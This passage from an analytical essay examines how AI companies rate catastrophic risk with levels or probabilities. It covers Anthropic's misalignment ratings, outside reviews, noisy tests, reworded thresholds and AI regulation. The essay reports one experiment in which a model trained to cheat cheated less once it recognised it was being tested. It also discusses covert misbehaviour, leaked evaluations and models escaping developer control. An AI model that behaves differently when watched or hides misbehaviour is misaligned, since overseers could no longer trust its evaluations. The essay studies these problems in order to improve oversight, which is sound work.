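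Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose we start with even odds of misalignment, and that two arguments would each make it "unlikely" (20%) on their own, while two others would each make it "somewhat unlikely" (35%). An argument that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% multiplies the odds against misalignment by 4, and one that lowers it to 35% multiplies them by 1.86. If the four arguments are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 1.86 × 1.86, or about 55 to 1 against. That is a probability of 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely.

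But each argument assumes Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to misbehave covertly. If the models did have such abilities, their past good behaviour would be much weaker evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would then fail.

Suppose that, after all the evidence, there is still a 10% chance that the first claim is wrong. Suppose also that the four arguments would then be worthless, so the probability of misalignment would go back to 50%. The overall probability is

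0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.6%.

That is nearly four times the earlier figure, and three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the shared assumption is wrong. More arguments of the same kind would barely reduce it, but evidence about whether models can hide misbehaviour would reduce it much more.

### What the sum may leave out

A sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", so the total must be at least "low". Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Both statements could be true if "low" means a smaller risk in the first rating than in the overall one, which readers could check if the ratings were given as numbers.

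The total can also be too low because a danger is missing from the list. Mowshowitz doesn't accept that eight pathways are enough. He argues that a company prepares for the dangers on its list, so its success against those is weak evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one.

The same report's section on chemical and biological weapons gives an example of a missing danger. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed that risk as very low without considering the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It later discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on those platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without these filters over 11 months, and they generated 133 million exchanges.

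Anthropic searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now rates the February risk as low instead of very low. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. An omission like this can affect more than one term in the sum because it is evidence of how carefully the company checked the others.

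### When uncertainty raises a verdict

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and said it was allowing for greater uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

This can be consistent if the rating reflects expected harm. Suppose the best guess for the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, uncertain by a factor of 3. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the average probability is about 0.13%. If new incidents leave the best guess at 0.1% but widen the uncertainty to a factor of 30, the average rises to about 0.8%. As with the skewed harms described earlier, a wider spread raises the average even when the best guess stays the same.

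Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic on this point. Even if he accepted all its main claims, he would want an overall rating of "low" because the whole argument might be mistaken. He doesn't accept them all and leans towards "medium", though he considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely.

The word "low" could mean that the best guess is now 0.8%, or that it is still 0.1% but the company trusts it less. The first case might call for stronger safeguards, whereas more research might quickly settle the second. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, so it isn't obvious what the new level changed in practice.

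Anthropic had already struggled to express smaller changes. In February, it rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Two months later, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. The company thought the risk had increased, but not by enough to reach the next level, so it had to describe the increase separately. Readers still couldn't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tripled.

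### A second opinion from the same evidence

An outside review can catch mistakes that the reviewers don't share. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. Its comments led METR to make minor changes but didn't change any conclusions.

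Reviewers in this position can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they will struggle to find problems that the company has missed. Suppose a company and a reviewer each overlook one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only one in 25. But if the reviewer sees only the company's account, and it doesn't mention the problems the company overlooked, the reviewer will overlook them too, and both will still miss one in five.

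Wider access can make a review more independent. For its November assessment of the report's section on automated research, METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. The company still supplied most of the evidence.

### From a noisy score to a decision

Anthropic's misalignment rating depends mainly on arguments. When a rating depends on test scores, chance adds further errors, which can interact with the aggregation rule in surprising ways.

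In an invented example, a company tests a model for four dangerous abilities and scores each from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more is high, and one from 40 to 59 is medium. The model's overall level is the highest of the four, and the company adds safeguards if that level is high.

The model's true score, the average it would get over endless testing, is 58 for each of the four abilities. At that score, each ability has a 0.8% chance per year of leading to an attack that does 10,000 units of damage. Safeguards would prevent these attacks and cost 100 units. Without them, the expected loss is 4 × 0.008 × 10,000 = 320 units, so the company should add them.

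Measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 4 points, which means that about two-thirds of them fall within 4 points of it. Two rounds of testing might go like this:

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 55, 61, 57, 59 | 56, 59, 54, 58 |
| Levels | Medium, high, medium, medium | All medium |
| Highest level | High | Medium |
| Action | Add safeguards | Do nothing |

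The average score fell by little more than a point, but the decision changed. Each ability has a 31% chance of scoring at least 60, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁴, or 77%. The company adds safeguards only in those cases and loses about 150 units on average, compared with 100 if it always added them.

Running 16 times as many trials would double the company's average loss to about 300 units. The standard deviation would shrink to 1 point, so each ability would have only a 2.3% chance of reaching 60, and the company would add safeguards 9% of the time.

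More accurate scores make the decision worse because noise had been hiding a fault in the rule, which uses only the highest risk level and doesn't account for there being four risks. When the tests are noisy, the model has four chances to cross the threshold by accident, one for each ability, so the rule often reaches the right decision for the wrong reason. Accurate tests remove these accidental crossings, so the rule reaches the right decision less often.

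A second model scores 62 for one ability and poses no risk from the other three. Its total risk is 1.2%, less than half that of the first model. With accurate tests, the company would add safeguards to the second model 98% of the time, but to the first only 9%.

The company could instead convert each of the four scores into a probability and add them up. Suppose the risk from each ability rises by 0.1 percentage points for every point on the test. Even with the noisier tests, the first model's estimated total would be 3.2%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. Safeguards are worthwhile above 1% (100/10,000), so the company would make the right decision more than 99% of the time.

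This depends on converting scores into probabilities correctly. If the conversion put every risk at a quarter of its true size, the estimated total would be 0.8% and the company would usually do nothing. An error of that size is quite possible if the conversion multiplies several uncertain factors. Still, the company could see that the decision depended on the conversion and work on improving it, which it would have no reason to do if it had only a verdict of "medium".

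### Where errors near a border matter

A score is most likely to give the wrong level when the true value is close to a border. The table shows this for a single ability, using the same test with a standard deviation of 4 points. The border at 60 is now in the right place, because safeguards against a single risk are worthwhile when that risk is above 1%.

| True score's distance from the border | Chance of the wrong level | Extra loss if the level is wrong | Average extra loss |
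|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 points | 23% | 30 | 6.8 |
| 6 points | 7% | 60 | 4.0 |
| 10 points | 0.6% | 100 | 0.6 |

A case exactly at the border is equally likely to be placed on either side, but the placement makes no difference because the burden of adding safeguards equals the harm they prevent. Far from the border, a mistake would cause a large loss but rarely happens. The average loss is greatest about 3 points from the border, where mistakes are fairly common and fairly serious.

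Errors near a border are therefore tolerable if the border matches the decision threshold, but they can cause large losses if it doesn't. The model with four scores of 58 was only 2 points below the border for each ability, but the loss from leaving out the safeguards was 220 units greater than the loss from adding them.

Borders between levels can also make people's disagreements look larger or smaller than they are. Anthropic asked one of its models, Mythos 5, to review the misalignment section using internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the move from "very low" to "low" as "genuinely contested", with senior staff on both sides. We can't tell how far apart their estimates were. If the border is at 0.5%, two people who put the risk at 0.4% and 0.6% will argue for different levels, while two who put it at 0.6% and 4% could agree on "low"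 without discovering that their estimates differ by almost a factor of seven.

### Testing until the model passes

A company that wants to avoid safeguards can exploit a noisy test by repeating it and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a model's true score for one ability is 62, and scores of 60 or above are rated high. If the test has a standard deviation of 4 points, the model has a 31% chance of scoring below 60 on a single run. If the company runs the test five times, the chance that the reported score is below 60 rises to 84%.

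Cautious evaluators could make the opposite mistake. If they report the highest of five results, a model with a true score of 58 has an 84% chance of a high rating. Averaging the five results works better than either approach and cuts the chance of the wrong level to 13%. But averaging reduces only errors that vary from one test to the next. If the test leaves out an important skill, every repeat will leave it out too.

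Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect, even when nobody intends to cheat. Developers might train 20 versions with slightly different safety methods, test each one once and keep the version with the lowest danger score. If all 20 have a true score of 62, the lowest measured score will be about 54.5 on average. The developers will think they have found a method that works, but a new test of the chosen version would give about 62. They can detect this by reserving one test for the final version.

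Keeping tests separate from training is hard. Mythos 5's review criticised part of the misalignment section as more reassuring than the full record supported. A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Mowshowitz also expects subtler effects, because developers who know what they will measure are likely to optimise for it, even if they never train a model on the test itself.

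A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The Risk Report describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, including by cheating. On a coding test called ImpossibleCode, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating. The same instructions made no significant difference before this training. Because Anthropic deliberately trained the model to pursue high scores, the result doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. But this kind of error always makes a model look safer than it is, so averaging more tests would make evaluators more confident without removing the error.

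Finally, a company can move the threshold and leave the score unchanged. The rewording of Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, described earlier, may have had this effect. The old test was whether a model could significantly help the relevant attackers, while the new one requires a model to replace scarce expertise. The Next Web reports that, according to the August assessment, Anthropic's models may meet the old test but do not meet the new one. Mowshowitz thinks that replacing expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that one.

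He expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it has crossed one. He accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict. But he wants companies to need much stronger reasons to change a rule, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold, and to accept some real downsides from following a rule they have come to think is wrong.

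## When should a decision use levels, estimates or both?

A company can define a capability level, and the safeguards it requires, before anyone has trained a model that reaches it. At that point nobody knows which release the definition will delay, so people can discuss the danger without arguing about lost revenue. When a valuable model is ready, the company only has to check whether it meets the definition.

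Outsiders can also check levels more easily than estimates. An auditor can check whether a model completed a certain task and whether the company then added the safeguards it promised. Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator may have to produce its own estimate to check a claim that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%.

Levels are easier to enforce than estimates, because a court could decide fairly easily whether a company had left out a promised safeguard but would struggle to decide whether an estimate of 0.3% should have been 0.6%. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large AI developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce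 it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Thresholds that changed as models approached

The case for levels depends on companies keeping to them. Anthropic's record in 2026, described in earlier sections, is the best-documented test of whether they do. Between April and July, the company changed its AI research threshold twice and reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons once, while its models were approaching both. As far as outsiders can tell, each change made the threshold harder to cross or left it just as hard.

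That doesn't prove bad faith. But a company that corrects its definitions honestly should sometimes find that one was too lenient, so a long run of changes in the same direction would be evidence of bad faith. Three changes are too few, because even if each were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three made the thresholds harder to cross.

OpenAI's record is more encouraging. It restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before concluding that the model was Critical, although a security incident gave it another reason to restrict the work.

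Mowshowitz recalls that the original idea was an if-then commitment, in which a company agrees in advance how it will respond if something happens. He no longer takes companies' thresholds literally, but he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release and when have seemed good so far.

Readers can at least detect a reworded threshold by comparing versions. To make rewording less tempting, a company could judge any model it is already testing under both the old and new wording, publish both verdicts and follow the stricter one. This would sometimes keep unnecessary safeguards in place for one release, but the company would gain nothing by rewriting a threshold in a hurry.

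### How a company could shade an estimate

Small changes to its inputs can move an estimate from one side of a limit to the other. Suppose a company has to keep the expected harm from a model below $100 million a year, and its analysts arrive at $300 million by multiplying six uncertain factors. If they lower each factor by 20%, the estimate falls by 74%, to $79 million. When each factor is uncertain by a factor of three, nobody could show that any of these changes was wrong. Even honest analysts may produce this result if they check their assumptions more carefully when the total is above the limit than when it is below.

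Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, or have a different person estimate each step towards a harm. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much AI helps someone obtain a pathogen and another how much it helps them release it. Someone who sees only one step can't tell which answer would bring the total below the limit. But a company that chose the steps and the assessors could still influence the result.

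When each danger has its own limit, a company can also split one danger into several so that it is allowed more total risk. US regulators once had separate limits for three dangers from rocket launches (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), each set at 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A combined limit also removes any gain from splitting.

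Companies can skew levels as well as estimates. A company that gives a model a small token budget, or stops testing after ten failed runs, will get a more reassuring score.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked about both problems in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). In September and October 2024, they put 98 statements to 166 experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society. The table shows the average response to some of these statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

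| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to apply | 1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
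| Only AI companies should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts worried almost equally about the quality of risk estimates and of capability tests, so the survey gives little reason to think that levels rest on firmer evidence than estimates do. But they wanted risk and capability thresholds to have different consequences. If a model exceeds a risk threshold, they thought the company should examine it further before release (1.49), but they were neutral on a strict rule, such as a ban on release (0.00). If a model exceeds a capability threshold, they thought the company should add safeguards (1.23), and pause development if it can't add adequate ones (0.83).

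These answers are opinions given before most of the events described here. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

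Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter have to use both levels and estimates. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers. The Code's examples range from a score of "moderate" to a matrix of percentages and euros. Companies must also define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may proceed with the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must decide what counts as acceptable and justify that decision.

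The companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. These forecasts can be probability distributions. The EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' frameworks, could compare the forecasts with what happens and learn which companies are overconfident.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. New York's act uses the same definition. An earlier draft of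 the California law set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

These figures define the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, but neither law provides a way to tell whether that chance is "material". The choice of size still matters because thresholds derived from harms to thousands of people, as OpenAI's are, could miss an attack that killed 200, which both state laws cover.

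The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are looser. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They can base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

| | Levels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required for the risks that the Code specifies | Required, but words are enough |
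| California and New York laws | Developers must describe their thresholds, which may have several tiers | Not required |
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds required, but not necessarily capability levels | Optional |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state laws, defends a transparency-based approach because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But if companies write their own thresholds, the law has to address how they reword them. The EU Code requires a log of how and why a framework has changed. California and New York require developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the 30-day rule would allow a company to release a model under a new threshold before anyone outside the company had seen that threshold.

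Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Many shaded estimates would probably be exempt.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit can establish whether a company followed its framework, but a company could pass with thresholds that are far too high.

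### Levels with numerical borders

Chemical plants and refineries use levels that have numbers behind them. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for automatic protection, such as a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high. For equipment that seldom has to act, the level depends on how likely it is to fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
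|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a level by working backwards from a limit on risk. Suppose the pressure in a reactor would become dangerous once every 10 years, and the company will accept at most one explosion every 20,000 years. The valve can then fail in no more than one emergency in 2,000, which requires level 3.

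A buyer can ask for level 3 equipment without repeating the calculation, and an engineer can combine the level with other probabilities. But each level covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. A level 3 valve might fail in one emergency in 1,100, which would allow an explosion every 11,000 years, nearly twice the accepted rate. The buyer therefore needs to specify the required failure probability as well as the level.

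AI companies could grade safeguards in this way, for example by how often a filter misses a request for help with a weapon. But worn valves fail more or less at random, while an attacker who finds a way past a filter can use it repeatedly and tell others. A filter that misses one test request in 1,000 might miss every request from that attacker. Software faults don't occur at random either, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers design and check software.

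### Separate likelihood, severity and confidence

A company could also replace a single level with separate statements about likelihood, severity and confidence. It might report a 0.1% chance per year of a biological attack, 100 to 10,000 deaths if one happens, and low confidence because nobody has tested how much the model helps novices. If the company later reported a higher risk, readers could see whether the danger had grown or the evidence had weakened. When Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low", readers had to work this out from the text.

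Medicine has a precedent for keeping confidence separate from action. Many medical guidelines use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can therefore strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would probably die without it.

Separate statements take more work, and a company still has to decide how to act on them. It could also use low confidence as an excuse to wait for more evidence before adding safeguards. It could prevent this by deciding in advance what it must do when confidence is low, such as keeping the safeguards until it has run more tests.

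### Store the number, publish the level

A company can publish a simple level and keep the estimate it is based on. Its analysts could then add up the estimates for eight dangers instead of taking the highest level. If the company moved a boundary between levels, they could also recalculate the old ratings and show which ones changed only because of the move.

The public would still see only the level, so someone independent would need access to the number. Two existing California rules could provide that access. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also keep, for five years, anything they redact from their published safety documents. Neither rule requires a probability, but a developer could include one.

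However, a written estimate creates a legal risk. If a company had recorded a 2% chance of an accident that later happened, the record would hurt its case in court. Its lawyers might prefer not to record estimates, so this design may work only if a regulator requires it.

### Safety margins and confidence bounds

The EU Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

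Suppose a score of 60 on a test marks a dangerous level, and better tools typically add 10 points to a model's score in the year after release. The company should then apply safeguards when a model's true score is 50. If measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 4 points, the company has to apply them at a measured score of about 43 to catch 95% of the models that will reach 60. At that threshold, a model with a true score of 45 also gets safeguards about two-thirds of the time, even though it will never reach 60.

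A company could instead base its rule on a confidence interval. If the rule requires safeguards only when the lower end of the interval is above the limit, the company can avoid them by running very few tests. Using the upper end gives it a reason to test more, because it has to add safeguards until the tests rule out a rate above the limit. On the simulated network attack described earlier, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 72 failed runs, so with a 5% limit, a company that stopped after ten would have to add safeguards.

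Because margins multiply along with the estimates they are attached to, analysts should use central estimates throughout and add one margin at the end.

### Three decisions

The best combination of levels and estimates depends on how often a decision comes up, whether anyone can reverse it and how soon people would learn if it was wrong.

| | Blocking a message | Adding safeguards to a model | Releasing a model's weights |
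|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Constantly | A few times a year | Once per model |
| Reversible? | Usually | Yes | No |
| Feedback | Quick on rule violations, rare on harm | Slow and partial | Mostly too late |

**Blocking a message.** This decision should rely mainly on estimates, because a company can label samples of messages and use them to correct its probabilities. It can combine estimates with severity levels by assigning a typical harm to each level. If blocking any message, harmful or not, does 50 units of harm, as assumed earlier, and low-, medium- and high-severity messages do 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, the company would block at probabilities above 50%, 5% and 0.5%, respectively. Moderators would still see simple levels. But the errors in current guard models are much larger than 0.5 percentage points, so for the most dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a nerve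 agent, a written rule that always blocks them is safer than a score.

**Adding safeguards to a model.** A capability level with a safety margin should be the main trigger, because the company has a lot at stake and gets little feedback. An estimate can help set the level and show which safeguards would prevent the most harm. The company could also add safeguards whenever its own estimate is high, even if the model is below the level, but need an outside review before using a low estimate to remove any. The company benefits from low estimates, so a high one is more believable. This rule would sometimes keep safeguards in place for too long, but the company could remove them once the reviewers agreed.

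**Releasing a model's weights.** Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The EU Code includes recalling a model among its responses to unacceptable risk, but a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Evaluators should therefore test the model without its safeguards and leave a margin large enough to cover years of improvement in the tools people use with it. The company should also set a capability level above which it won't release weights.

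In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector experts tended to disagree that open models should have separate thresholds (−0.42), while the other experts tended to agree (0.52).

Below that level, a company can use estimates, but it should include the value of waiting. Suppose open weights would bring 100 units of benefit a year for three years, compared with offering the model only through the company's own servers. Suppose the weights also have a 5% chance of enabling an attack that does 4,000 units of damage. Releasing them now has an expected value of 300 − 200 = 100 units.

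If the company first offered the model on its own servers for a year, and learned for certain whether the weights were dangerous, the expected value would be 0.95 × 200 = 190 units. If a year of use exposed only half of dangerous models, the expected value would be 95 units, and releasing the weights immediately would be slightly better. The company would probably learn a lot from a year of monitored use about common misuse, such as fraud, but much less about whether the weights could help someone carry out a rare and very destructive attack.
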